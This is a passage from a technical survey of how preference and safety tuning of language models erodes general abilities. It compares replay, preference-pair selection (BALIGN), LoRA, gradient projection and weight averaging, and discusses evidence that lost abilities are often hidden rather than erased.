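which rewards the model for giving a high probability to text $x$ from GPT-3's pretraining data, just as pretraining had. They set $\gamma=27.8$ and kept $\beta=0.02$. Training ran for 256,000 episodes, each consisting of one prompt and one response, and for every episode they drew eight pretraining examples at random, or about two million in all. At each step they added the gradient from the pretraining text to the gradient from the reward.

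These results are for the 175-billion-parameter models with worked examples in the prompt. The first two tests use F1, a measure of overlap with the correct answer, and the third uses BLEU.

| Test | GPT-3 | SFT only | RLHF | RLHF with pretraining mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
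| HellaSwag (% correct) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

Reading comprehension on SQuADv2 recovered completely, and HellaSwag ended above GPT-3. DROP and translation recovered most of what they had lost. Recovery was weaker when the prompt had no worked examples. SQuADv2 had fallen from 64.3 to 43.7 and came back to 59.9, while DROP had fallen from 27.5 to 13.1 and came back only to 15.2. The SFT-only model scored 15.8 on DROP in that format, so most of the loss may have come from SFT rather than RLHF. (The RLHF models started from a separate SFT run, so the comparison isn't exact.)

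This replay reduced preference learning very little by the most direct measure, human comparisons of responses. Contractors liked the models about as much with the pretraining mix as without it, although the larger models did slightly worse with it on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3. Raising $\gamma$ lowered the reward model's score, but the exact value of $\gamma$ hardly affected human ratings.

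Mixing pretraining data into RLHF, however, reversed some of the gains in truthfulness. TruthfulQA consists of questions that invite common misconceptions. In its standard question-and-answer format, the 1.3B version of GPT-3 answered truthfully 31% of the time. RLHF raised this to 55%, but with the pretraining mix it was only 30%, erasing the gain. The largest model lost much less, falling from 76% with RLHF alone to 71% with the mix, compared with 28% for GPT-3 at that size. A plausible explanation is that internet text contains the same misconceptions, so training on more of it restores the habit of repeating them along with useful abilities.

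Replay can repeat only a small fraction of pretraining in any practical run. InstructGPT's RLHF stage, including the replayed pretraining data, took under 2% of the computation of pretraining, so it can't have repeated more than that share of the original training. The share was probably closer to half that, since adding replay doubled the training time. Abilities that appear rarely in the pretraining data may hardly appear in such a small sample. When InstructGPT used four pretraining examples per episode instead of eight, the model's loss on pretraining text often rose throughout the run. Using 32 gave better human ratings in early experiments, but training took several times as long.

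Kirkpatrick and colleagues had already objected that replay becomes impractical when there are many old tasks, because the amount of stored data has to grow with the number of tasks. Replay may also become less effective over longer training runs. When Ouyang and colleagues trained the 1.3B model with the pretraining mix for twice as many episodes, its DROP and SQuADv2 scores fell from above GPT-3's to slightly below.

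Many developers start from a model whose pretraining data are not public, so they have to replay other data. Sun and colleagues mixed in general examples from UltraFeedback, which removed nearly all the safety gain for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, as it did for Llama. DPO on safety data alone raised Qwen's StrongReject score from 44.8 to 63.6, but with the general data mixed in, the score reached only 46.9. There was also little lost performance to recover, because DPO on safety data alone had lowered Qwen's IFEval score by only about one point.

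The proportions may be partly to blame. In their SFT runs, adding the general examples increased the training text from 4.0 to 25.2 million tokens, so only about a sixth of it was safety data. Training also took 4 hours 5 minutes instead of 1 hour 49. UltraFeedback also teaches preferences of its own in a way that a random sample of web pages does not. Replay can also use the model's own text. In *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026) reduced forgetting during reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks by replaying the model's earlier successful answers.

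### Choosing the preference pairs

Some preference pairs do more damage than others, so a developer can also reduce forgetting by leaving the worst ones out. This is the idea behind BALIGN, a method that Kim and colleagues published in August 2026. It gives every pair three risk scores before DPO begins:

- The first uses the starting model's average log-probability per token for the preferred response, minus the same average for the rejected one. If the difference is large and positive, the model already agrees with the preference and has little to learn from it. If it is large and negative, training has to overturn a strong habit. Both raise the risk score, but for Llama a positive difference counts three times as much as a negative one of the same size.
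- The second is the difference in length between the two responses. DPO adds up log-probabilities over all the tokens in a response, so a big difference in length can swamp the difference in quality.
- The third is how closely the wording of the prompt and preferred response resembles a sample of general-ability data. It uses TF–IDF, a way of comparing texts by the words they share that gives more weight to unusual words.

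BALIGN puts the three scores on a common scale and adds them, with a weight on the third. It keeps the pairs with the lowest totals, by default 5% of the dataset. Scoring the pairs takes at most one pass through the starting model.

To check the scores, Kim and colleagues sorted HH-RLHF, a dataset of human preferences, into five equal groups by each score and trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on one group at a time. They measured forgetting ($F$) with five tests, covering knowledge, instruction following, reasoning, coding and maths, and measured alignment gain on held-out pairs. From the lowest-risk to the highest-risk group on the first score, forgetting rose from 0.08 to 3.48 points and the gain fell from 3.33 to 1.75. For length, forgetting rose from 0.38 to 2.19 points and the gain changed little.

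The results for the third score did not match Kim and colleagues' theory that pairs resembling general data should interfere more with general abilities. Forgetting was about the same in the lowest-scoring and highest-scoring groups (0.95 and 0.85 points), while the alignment gain fell from 3.80 to 1.67. The score seems useful for finding pairs that teach preferences well, but there is no sign in this experiment that it can be used to find the pairs that cause forgetting.

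The main results compare the 5% of the data that BALIGN selects with the full dataset and with a random 5%. Each cell gives the points of general ability lost, then the points of alignment gained.

| Model and training goal | All pairs | Random 5% | BALIGN's 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, helpfulness | 5.35 / 3.76 | 2.09 / 3.16 | 0.86 / 4.61 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, harmlessness | 5.42 / 8.67 | 1.08 / 7.00 | 0.93 / 10.82 |
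| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, helpfulness | 2.31 / 3.33 | 1.13 / 1.92 | 0.38 / 3.39 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, harmlessness | 1.49 / 8.06 | 0.70 / 3.46 | 0.13 / 8.37 |

Much of the reduction in forgetting came simply from training on less data. The random 5% achieved between 58% and 97% of BALIGN's reduction. For Llama trained on harmlessness, the gap between the two subsets is 0.15 points, little more than the effect of solving one extra problem on HumanEval, a 164-problem coding test. BALIGN clearly improved on random selection in preference learning. Its subset always gained at least slightly more than the full dataset, whereas the random subset always gained less.

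However, a small dataset does not guarantee low forgetting. Selective DPO, another selection method, also used 5% of the pairs. For helpfulness on Llama, it gained 5.64 points, one point more than BALIGN, but lost 5.18 points of general ability, nearly as much as training on all the pairs. So BALIGN gave up some preference learning there compared with the best alternative.

These gains are in ranking existing responses. They don't show that people would prefer what the tuned model writes, which is what InstructGPT's contractors judged. Kim and colleagues also tuned BALIGN's settings separately for each model on held-out data, and drew the general-ability sample from the same family of datasets as the tests. It is unknown whether the selected pairs would also preserve an ability outside those five tests, such as translation.

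Kim and colleagues varied DPO's $\beta$ over 0.01, 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, and kept 0.1 as the default. Changing $\beta$ mostly traded one goal for the other, with lower values generally favouring alignment gain and higher values favouring retention, as the KL example would suggest. BALIGN, which changes the preference pairs, had a better trade-off curve than the methods they compared it with across the whole range.

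## Restricting or averaging the weight change

Penalties, replay and data selection all let training change any weight. Developers can also restrict the directions in which the weights move, or train without restriction and then undo part of the change. Neither approach needs much of the old data.

### What LoRA restricts

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes a weight matrix $W$ and trains a correction to it, so that the layer uses

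$$W'=W+BA,$$

apart from a constant scaling factor. If $W$ has $m$ rows and $n$ columns, then $B$ is $m\times r$ and $A$ is $r\times n$, where the rank $r$ is small. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 16, LoRA trains 131,072 numbers in place of 16.8 million, or 0.8%. $B$ starts at zero, so at first the model behaves exactly as it did before.

The correction depends on only $r$ directions in the layer's input and changes only $r$ directions in its output. If an input is perpendicular to the rows of $A$, the layer's output is the same as before tuning. But LoRA does not limit the size of the correction, and training picks the directions using the new data alone. LoRA therefore does not protect an old ability that depends on one of those directions.

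Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, measured how the restriction affects forgetting in Llama-2-7B, a base model. They trained it on code or mathematics, either by continued pretraining on up to 20 billion tokens of raw text or by SFT on questions and answers (73 million tokens for code, 103 million for maths), with up to 16 passes over the data. They used full fine-tuning and LoRA at ranks 16, 64 and 256, and tuned the learning rate for each method. They measured learning with HumanEval (coding) and GSM8K (school maths), and retention with the average score on three common-sense and science tests.

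| Training | Best score on the new skill: full / LoRA, rank 256 | Retention score: full / LoRA, rank 256 |
|---|---|---|
| Code, continued pretraining | 26.3 / 22.4 | 54.5 / 61.7 |
| Code, SFT | 49.7 / 49.8 | 41.4 / 50.9 (rank 64) |
| Maths, continued pretraining | 29.3 / 20.3 | 61.3 / 61.6 |
| Maths, SFT | 64.2 / 63.4 | 55.9 / 56.7 |

(The retention scores do not always come from the same point in training as the best learning scores.)

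In code, LoRA forgot less than full fine-tuning at any coding score that both methods reached. In maths, the trade-off curves for continued pretraining roughly overlapped at first, but full fine-tuning went on to reach much higher GSM8K scores with no extra forgetting. Full fine-tuning also had a slightly better curve for SFT on maths. The raw maths text was largely ordinary English sentences and caused the least forgetting of the four datasets, so there may have been little forgetting for LoRA to prevent.

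LoRA at rank 256 matched full fine-tuning on code and still forgot less, so learning less does not fully explain why LoRA forgets less. It could explain the result at lower ranks, which did learn less, with rank 16 reaching 35.8% on HumanEval and rank 64 reaching 41.7% after four passes of SFT on code. Training with weight decay or dropout, two standard ways of restraining training, led to about as much forgetting as plain full fine-tuning. In the experiment closest to ordinary post-training, which used a mixture of chat and other tasks, even low-rank LoRA matched full fine-tuning in chat quality, and it forgot less after six passes.

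### When LoRA matches full fine-tuning

Later experiments have narrowed the conditions under which LoRA learns less than full fine-tuning. *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 report from the AI company Thinking Machines, compared the two methods on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models at ranks from 1 to 512. On small and medium-sized SFT datasets, LoRA reached the same loss as full fine-tuning. It fell behind when the data exceeded what the added weights could store, and in some cases when each update averaged over a large batch of examples. It also needed a learning rate about ten times higher and had to cover the feed-forward layers as well as the attention layers. Attention-only LoRA did worse even with the same number of trained weights.

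Rank-1 LoRA was enough for reinforcement learning on maths problems. Thinking Machines explains this by comparing the amount of information in the training signal with the number of trainable weights. If each attempt yields about one bit (right or wrong), 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each yield 320,000 bits, while rank-1 LoRA on Llama-3.1-8B has about 3 million trainable weights. A human preference between two responses is also a single bit, so a low-rank weight change might be enough for preference tuning too. The argument is weaker for DPO, which also trains on the full text of fixed responses. The company did not test DPO or RLHF, and it did not measure forgetting.

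Some reported differences between methods may come from the learning rate. *Learning Rate Matters* (2026) compares LoRA with several of its variants and finds that they peak at similar scores when each has a suitable rate, though one variant needs less than a tenth of plain LoRA's rate. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) also finds that scores depend on the learning rate, in a model that classifies prompts as safe or unsafe. With learning rates fixed in advance, full fine-tuning scored 84.6% and LoRA 82.6%. LoRA scored 86.3–86.9% at between an eighth and a half of its fixed rate, and 68.0% at five times the fixed rate.

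A high learning rate can also remove LoRA's advantage in retention. In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) broke weight matrices down into directions, each with its own strength. LoRA often added strong new directions unlike any in the original matrix, while full fine-tuning almost never did. They call these directions "intruder dimensions" and found that they cause forgetting. In a LLaMA2-7B model trained on maths at rank 256, cutting the strongest intruder in each matrix to 30% of its strength removed a third of the forgetting and lowered accuracy on the new task by only 0.1%. On RoBERTa, a much smaller language model, high learning rates produced more intruders, and LoRA then forgot more than full fine-tuning. It also forgot more when RoBERTa learned six tasks in a row, because each task added more intruders.

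The result on sequences matters for alignment, which often involves several training stages. Sun and colleagues included LoRA as a comparison in their safety training. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct started with a score of 67.3% on IFEval, which measures instruction-following. After DPO alone, it scored 59.0% with LoRA and 41.2% with full fine-tuning. After SFT followed by DPO, the order reversed, with 16.8% for LoRA and 43.3% for full fine-tuning. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, LoRA was already slightly behind after DPO alone (61.6% against 63.2%) and much further behind after both stages (29.4% against 51.9%). Accumulated intruders could explain why LoRA did so badly after two stages, but so could its learning rate, which was 100 times the rate that the researchers list for full training.

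### Adding a curvature penalty to LoRA

LaLoRA, which Sliwa, Schneider and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Mitigating Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation*, gives LoRA some information about the old abilities. It adds a penalty in the style of EWC, but only on the entries of $A$ and $B$:

$$\lambda\sum_i F_i\,(\phi_i-\phi_i^{0})^2,$$

where $\phi_i$ is one of those entries, $\phi_i^0$ is its value before training, and $\lambda$ and $F_i$ have the same meanings as in EWC. Restricting the penalty to LoRA's weights makes it cheap enough to compute on a single graphics processor. Sliwa and colleagues had no access to the pretraining data, so they estimated $F_i$ from one batch each of three common-sense and science datasets.

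They trained Llama-3.2-3B, a base model, on GSM8K at rank 16. The first column of results is the average score on the three old tasks.

| Method | Old tasks | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 60.9 | 24.8 |
| LaLoRA, set to favour retention | 64.9 | 24.0 |
| LaLoRA, set to favour learning | 63.5 | 25.3 |
| Equal penalty, set to favour retention | 65.7 | 18.4 |
| Equal penalty, set to favour learning | 63.3 | 24.8 |

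LaLoRA recovered 4 points on the old tasks with almost no loss in learning. An equal penalty on all the LoRA weights recovered slightly more but lost 6.4 points on GSM8K, much as Kirkpatrick and colleagues had found with digit recognition. When set to favour learning, the two penalties differed by no more than half a point, well within the variation between the three runs. The curvature estimates therefore seem to help mainly when retention is the priority. The same three datasets were used to estimate curvature and test retention, which favours the method, but estimates from WinoGrande or ARC-Challenge alone still reduced forgetting on all three.

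### Removing protected directions from the update

Gradient projection protects old abilities more selectively. It estimates which directions of change would affect them and removes those directions from every update. Sun and colleagues apply it to safety training as follows:

1. They take a small set of examples for each ability they want to protect. They used 200 examples of helpful answers and 200 of truthful ones.
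2. They compute the gradient of the loss on each set, which gives two reference gradients, $g_1$ and $g_2$.
3. They make the two perpendicular and give each a length of 1, using the Gram–Schmidt procedure. The first direction is $u_1=g_1/\lVert g_1\rVert$. For the second, they subtract from $g_2$ the part that lies along $u_1$ and rescale what remains. If almost nothing remains, they drop it.
4. At each training step they compute the safety gradient $g$ and subtract the parts that lie along the protected directions:
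$$\tilde g=g-\langle g,u_1\rangle u_1-\langle g,u_2\rangle u_2 .$$
5. They update the weights with $\tilde g$ in place of $g$. Every 30 steps in SFT, or every 5 in DPO, they recompute the reference gradients, since these change as the weights move.

The same rule works for any preference gradient. For example, if a model has two weights, a preference gradient of $(3,4)$ and one protected direction, $(1,0)$, projection removes the part of the gradient along that direction, $(3,0)$, and leaves $(0,4)$. For a small step of size $\eta$, the preference loss drops by approximately $\eta$ times the inner product of the original gradient with the update direction. This is $\eta(3^2+4^2)=25\eta$ without projection and $\eta(3\times0+4\times4)=16\eta$ with it, so projection reduces the step's progress by 36%.

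The share of progress lost depends only on the angle $\varphi$ between the gradient and the protected direction. Here $\cos\varphi=3/5$, so the lost share is $\cos^2\varphi=9/25=0.36$. Protecting a direction avoids any loss only when it is perpendicular to the gradient, and it prevents all progress when the two are parallel. If several protected directions are perpendicular to each other, the total lost share is the sum of their individual shares.

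A larger step can recover part of the lost progress. If the projected step is as long as the original one, progress is $20\eta$ rather than $25\eta$. Sun and colleagues prove that, to a first approximation, no direction perpendicular to the reference gradients lowers the safety loss faster than the projected one. But longer steps make that approximation less accurate and weaken the protection.

The projection also does not depend on whether an update would help or harm the old ability. If the gradient of the general loss is $(-1,0)$, the unprojected step in the example would raise that loss. If the gradient is $(1,0)$, the same step would lower the loss and improve the general ability as a side effect. The projected update is $(0,4)$ in both cases. Gradient projection can therefore give up improvements as well as prevent losses.

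These are the results for safety training. Each cell gives the scores of the starting model, the model after ordinary training, and the model trained with projection. SimpleQA consists of short factual questions.

| Model and training | StrongReject (safety) | IFEval | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, SFT | 56.6 / 97.3 / 94.8 | 67.3 / 57.1 / 60.3 | 1.90 / 0.72 / 2.88 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, DPO | 56.6 / 97.7 / 85.9 | 67.3 / 41.2 / 63.8 | 1.90 / 0.25 / 3.05 |
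| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, SFT | 44.8 / 90.5 / 87.4 | 64.3 / 57.3 / 63.0 | 3.33 / 0.79 / 3.61 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, DPO | 44.8 / 63.6 / 72.6 | 64.3 / 63.2 / 63.4 | 3.33 / 1.57 / 3.35 |

For SFT, projection lost about 3 points on StrongReject and recovered 3 to 6 points on IFEval. For DPO on Llama, it lost nearly 12 points on safety and recovered more than 22 on instruction-following. For DPO on Qwen, it improved both. The geometry does not predict the safety gain, because removing part of a gradient can only slow the first-order decrease in training loss, but the safety score evidently did not track the training loss here. None of the ten benchmarks measured refusals of harmless requests, so some of the remaining degradation could have gone unnoticed.

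The choice of reference data mattered. For DPO on Qwen, protecting only the helpfulness direction left the SimpleQA score at 1.94%, while protecting only truthfulness brought it to 3.17%. This suggests that the method preserves the abilities a developer thinks to include in that data. But in SFT on the same model, when Sun and colleagues used 200 school maths problems as the only reference data, the score recovered from 0.79% to 3.44%. It is not obvious why maths problems protect factual recall when general chat does so little.

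Recomputing the reference gradients also had mixed effects. For DPO on Qwen, never updating them left SimpleQA at 1.50%, so the estimates do seem to become outdated. Updating every 2 steps instead of every 5 raised StrongReject from 72.6 to 80.6 but lowered IFEval from 63.4% to 59.9%, which suggests that fresher estimates don't always give better protection. SFT with projection took 2 hours 56 minutes, longer than plain SFT but shorter than mixing in general data.

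A stricter version protects what each layer does with its inputs. Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, run general-purpose text through the starting model and collect the inputs to a layer as the columns of a matrix $K$. They then allow only changes $\Delta$ for which $\Delta K=0$, so that

$$(W+\Delta)K=WK.$$

The layer's outputs on those inputs stay the same however large $\Delta$ becomes, whereas Sun and colleagues' protection holds only for small steps. Real inputs use almost every direction at least slightly, so Niu and colleagues also allow changes along directions that the inputs barely use, which makes the protection approximate. They apply the method to reinforcement learning for safety and drop the KL penalty because they argue that it pulls the model back towards unsafe behaviour. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct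 and Llama3-8B-Instruct, they report better safety than existing methods with almost no loss on seven general benchmarks.

### Averaging the weights after training

Weight averaging leaves training alone and blends the models from before and after it:

$$\theta_{\text{avg}}=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_0+\alpha\,\theta .$$

Here $\theta_0$ is the starting model, $\theta$ is the tuned model and $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1. A developer can try many values of $\alpha$ without retraining.

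An idealized case shows why a blend can be better than a proportional compromise. Suppose the old loss is lowest at $\theta_0$, the new loss is lowest at $\theta$, and both rise as parabolas along the line between them. The blend then keeps $1-(1-\alpha)^2$ of the improvement and incurs $\alpha^2$ of the damage. With $\alpha=0.5$ that is 75% of the improvement for 25% of the damage, and with $\alpha=0.2$ it is 36% for 4%. In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin and colleagues found that averaging had a better trade-off curve than nearly every other remedy. They recommend $\alpha=0.2$, which they found reduced the tax without hurting alignment, a better result than the parabolas would suggest.

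Their layer-by-layer version, heterogeneous model averaging (HMA), gives each block of layers a ratio of its own. OpenLLaMA-3B has 26 layers, which they split into layers 1–8, 9–17 and 18–26. They fix the average of the three ratios and then look for the combination with the highest reward:

$$\max_{\alpha_1,\alpha_2,\alpha_3}\;\mathbb{E}\,[r(x,y)]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \tfrac13(\alpha_1+\alpha_2+\alpha_3)=\alpha,$$

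where the responses $y$ come from the blended model. The search uses no data on the old abilities. It relies on the assumption that fixing the average ratio roughly fixes the amount of forgetting, which is plausible only while there are few ratios to adjust. When Lin and colleagues used six or nine blocks, the reward went up but reading comprehension went down. With three blocks, HMA improved on plain averaging for both DPO and rejection-sampling fine-tuning. The gains on Zephyr-7B-Gemma, a model tuned from Google's Gemma-7B, were small: its win rate rose from 11.3% to 11.5% and its reading score from 41.15 to 42.45.

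The joint gain in reward and general abilities from averaging only the lowest block also appeared in models tuned with DPO and PPO. Lin and colleagues explain this with a simplified classifier. Each of two models relies on $n$ features of its input, $n_o$ of which are common to both, and any feature may fail. If the tasks are similar, an averaged model can use both sets, which are less likely to fail together. The advantage over averaging models of unrelated tasks increases with $\sqrt{2n/(n+n_o)}$, which is 1.41 when the models share no features and 1 when they share them all, at which point the advantage disappears. Lower layers represent basic features such as word meanings, which both chat and translation need, so averaging should help most there.

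The explanation fits the pattern, but a tuned model starts as a copy of $\theta_0$ and probably shares most of its features, and the theory predicts little gain when most features are shared. A simpler explanation may be that some of RLHF's changes to the lower layers served neither goal, so partly undoing them helped both.

Sun and colleagues tested LoRA, averaging and projection in the same safety training. The percentages below, calculated from their scores for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, show how much of ordinary full training's StrongReject gain and IFEval loss each method produced. An ideal method would produce 100% of the gain and 0% of the loss.

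| Method | DPO: safety gain kept | DPO: IFEval loss remaining | SFT: safety gain kept | SFT: IFEval loss remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 75% | 32% | 98% | 158% |
| Averaging | 40% | 15% | 51% | 33% |
| Projection | 71% | 13% | 94% | 69% |

Projection was clearly better than averaging for DPO. For SFT, averaging kept more instruction-following and projection kept more safety, so the choice depends on how much a developer values each. But the table has only one averaged model per column, and other values of $\alpha$ would have given different compromises.

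## The view that abilities are hidden, not lost

Penalties, projection and averaging are all meant to stop training from damaging an old ability. But tuning may only have suppressed the ability, by changing which task the model performs in response to a prompt. After chat training, for example, a model might respond to a French sentence given without instructions with a friendly comment instead of a translation, even though it could still translate the sentence.

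In *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference* (2024), Suhas Kotha, Jacob Springer and Aditi Raghunathan proposed that a model implicitly infers from each prompt which task to perform, and that fine-tuning biases this inference towards the tasks in the new data. In *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic* (2026), Palit, Draye and colleagues describe the 2024 result as showing that a different prompt can restore abilities that seemed lost.

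Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Function Vectors for Characterizing and Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting*, express the idea as a formula. With a list of separate tasks $t$ in place of their continuous variable, it is

$$P(y\mid x)=\sum_t P(t\mid x)\,P(y\mid x,t).$$

Here $P(t\mid x)$ is how strongly the prompt $x$ triggers task $t$, and $P(y\mid x,t)$ is how likely the answer $y$ is once the model is doing that task. Suppose a starting model treats 90% of a test's prompts as requests for translation and gets 80% of those right, for a score of 72%. If tuning cuts the 90% to 40%, the score falls to 32%, though the model translates as well as before. If tuning instead leaves the 90% unchanged and cuts accuracy from 80% to about 36%, the score is also 32%. A clearer prompt could restore the score only in the first case.

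### Changing the task from inside the model

Jiang and colleagues looked for the cause inside the model. They used SFT with LoRA to train four chat models with 7 to 13 billion parameters on sequences of language tasks. For each task, they computed a "function vector" by averaging the activity of each of the ten attention heads that matter most when the model does the task from worked examples, then summing those averages. They added the original model's vector for HellaSwag, the sentence-completion test, to one layer of the tuned model. In one setting, this raised the HellaSwag score by 7.3 points on average. In another, subtracting the newly trained task's vector raised the score from 39.5 to 49.1.

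The researchers add the same vector for every question, so it can't contain the answers, and the tuned weights must still have supported some of what the model seemed to have lost. The reported gain is probably somewhat overstated, because they tried five layers and reported the best. Some scores also recovered without any intervention. Llama-2-7B-chat's score on an object-counting test fell to 67% of its original value during one sequence of tasks, but was at 122% two tasks later.

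If the model merely fails to recognize the task, five worked examples in the prompt should help. But in all twelve combinations of model and task sequence that Jiang and colleagues report in detail, the average score on general tests fell further with five examples than with none. After a sequence of classification tasks, Llama-2-7B-chat's HellaSwag score fell from 57.9 to 47.4 without examples and from 59.0 to 24.2 with them. They explain this by saying that training had also distorted how the model infers a task from examples. That may be right, but it makes the hypothesis hard to refute, because the result of a prompt can then support it but not count against it.

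Their training method, which penalizes changes to the function vectors, provides better support. Adding it to four existing continual learning methods on Llama-2-7B-chat raised average scores on general tests by 5.4 points without examples in the prompt and by 17.5 points with them. The method also includes a KL penalty on the outputs, so the gains may not come entirely from preserving the function vectors.

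### Spurious forgetting

*Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (Zheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025) describes a model's performance as a combination of underlying knowledge and "task alignment", the ability to apply that knowledge in the way a task requires. The term does not refer to alignment with human values. Forgetting is spurious when the model loses task alignment but keeps the knowledge.

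To separate the two, they needed to control what a model knew. They invented 200,000 people, each with a name and six attributes, such as a birthday, a university and an employer, drawn largely at random. They trained a language model from scratch on biographies of 100,000 of these people and fine-tuned it to answer questions about people from that group. Then they fine-tuned it on questions about 20,000 people new to it. Within 150 steps, accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

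The researchers then took copies of the model from different points in training, trained each copy for one pass on half of the old questions and tested it on the other half. Copies from the first 150 steps scored nearly 100%, and the final model scored 96%. Knowing one person's birthday doesn't help predict another's, so this brief retraining could teach the model only how to answer, and nearly all the held-out answers must have been in the weights throughout.

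Zheng and colleagues also compared the directions in which the weights moved. The first 150 steps moved them in almost the same directions as the earlier question-answering stage had, which suggests that these steps were undoing that stage. Later steps moved them in very different directions, especially in the bottom layers, nearest the input. The researchers concluded that the bottom layers are crucial for task alignment and tried freezing them, along with the input embeddings that turn tokens into numbers.

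They support this with a simplified network of $L$ linear layers, in which training can shift the final output by at most

$$L\,\epsilon\,(1+\delta)^{L-1}\,\lVert X^0\rVert,$$

where $X^0$ is the input, $\delta$ limits the size of each layer's weights and $\epsilon$ limits how much training changes them. Freezing $n$ layers replaces the first $L$ with $L-n$. However, this bound shrinks by the same amount if the frozen layers are at the top, so the case for freezing the bottom ones rests on the measurements.

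The results below are for the invented people, in percent correct.

| Method | Old questions | New questions |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 11.2 | 99.9 |
| EWC | 13.5 | 99.9 |
| Gradient projection | 13.3 | 99.9 |
| Freezing the bottom 7 layers, stopping early | 44.2 | 99.9 |
| Replay of 20% of the old data | 76.9 | 99.9 |

Freezing worked much better than the other methods that used no old data. The model still could not give more than half of the old answers, although the recovery test had shown that nearly all of them survive even plain fine-tuning. EWC did badly because its importance estimates did not single out the bottom layers. Gradient projection, as tested here, removed the average direction in which ten trial runs had undone the old task, and that direction varied a good deal from run to run. Sun and colleagues' safety training instead projects out the current gradients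 of the old abilities, so this failure is weak evidence against their method.

Freezing layers can also hinder learning. When Llama-3-8B-Instruct learned eight varied tasks in sequence, freezing its bottom three layers raised the final average score from 47.4 to 53.2. When the same model learned new facts through a series of edits, freezing three layers from the start lowered the success rate from 62.5% to 53.8%. Freezing only one layer, and only after the first batch of edits, raised the rate to 70.9%. Zheng and colleagues explain that an instruction-tuned model already has the task alignment for familiar kinds of request, but has to change its bottom layers to learn an unfamiliar format.

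Preference tuning usually follows SFT and keeps the same chat format, so by this reasoning it should tolerate freezing fairly well. The experiments all used fine-tuning on fixed examples, though, not DPO or RLHF. (In one of them, refusals that fine-tuning had removed came back after very little retraining, which bears on how durable alignment itself is.)

### When hidden facts return without help

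Zheng and colleagues needed old questions to bring back the old answers. Palit and colleagues found a case in which training on new facts alone first hid the old facts and then partly uncovered them. Like Zheng and colleagues, they used invented people, but they split the possible answers, such as towns and employers, in half. They first taught a small transformer about group A, whose answers all came from one half, and group B, whose answers all came from the other. They then fine-tuned it on new people whose answers came only from B's half.

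Recall of group A collapsed, partly recovered even though group A never reappeared in training, and then declined slowly. When the new answers came from both halves, recall declined slowly without collapsing.

A very small model reproduces this pattern. Each fact $i$ has a key, a vector that stands for the question:

$$k_i=\sqrt{\alpha}\,\mu+\sqrt{1-\alpha}\,e_i,$$

where $\mu$ is common to all facts, $e_i$ belongs to one fact alone and $\alpha$ sets how much the keys have in common. If training changes the weights by $\Delta W$, the model's internal representation of an old fact moves by

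$$\Delta W k_i=\sqrt{\alpha}\,\Delta W\mu+\sqrt{1-\alpha}\,\Delta W e_i .$$

The term with $\mu$ is the same for every fact. It shifts them all towards the answers in the new data, which then outweigh group A's answers, but it preserves the differences between the facts. The term with $e_i$ changes each fact separately, and it is this term that permanently erodes the knowledge.

The common shift comes first because it is much faster. The shared part of the errors on the new facts enters every representation with weight $\alpha$, while the error on one of $n$ new facts enters its own representation with weight $1/n$. In the simulations $\alpha$ was 0.5 and $n$ was 128, so the shared part had 64 times the weight.

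The recovery depends on normalization, a step in every transformer that rescales representations to a fixed size. Because the size is fixed, the part of a representation that identifies the particular fact shrinks as the common shift grows. This doesn't harm recall of the new facts until the model has learned them individually. The shift then interferes with recalling them, so further training reduces it, which makes the old facts retrievable again too. When Palit and colleagues subtracted the common shift from the transformer's outputs, the collapse disappeared and only the slow decline remained.

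They then tested OLMo 2 1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, on 422 real facts that it knew. Fine-tuning on invented people produced the same collapse, recovery and slow decline. When they fine-tuned it on which company makes which real product, the old facts never came back, even after the model had learned all the new ones. Palit and colleagues attribute the difference to the names, because a car model's name suggests its maker, while an invented person's name gives no clue to their employer. The common shift therefore keeps helping with the products, so training does not reverse it.

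The knowledge had mostly survived in both cases. Removing only the strongest direction from the change in each weight matrix restored most of the old facts, whereas removing a random direction of the same size did nothing. The edit also lowered accuracy on the new facts, but the edited model recalled more old facts than an unedited model with the same accuracy on the new ones.

Preference data probably resemble the facts about products more than the facts about invented people, because what makes one response polite or safe also applies to many others. If the same mechanism operates in preference tuning, continued tuning would not restore the abilities it had hidden. This extrapolates a long way from factual recall in one small pretrained model, and the two sets of new facts also differed in other ways.

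### What re-prompting and relearning can show

Changing the prompt doesn't change the weights, so if a new prompt restores an ability that seemed lost after tuning, the weights still supported that ability, provided the prompt doesn't give away the answers. Researchers should also test the starting model with the same prompt, because a better prompt may raise both models' scores without narrowing the gap between them. If the new prompt doesn't restore the ability, that is much weaker evidence that the ability is gone, because another prompt might have worked.

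The InstructGPT results allow a rough test of this kind on preference tuning. Adding worked examples to the prompt narrowed the gap between the largest RLHF model and GPT-3 from 14.4 to 7.5 points on DROP, but only from 20.6 to 17.8 on SQuADv2.

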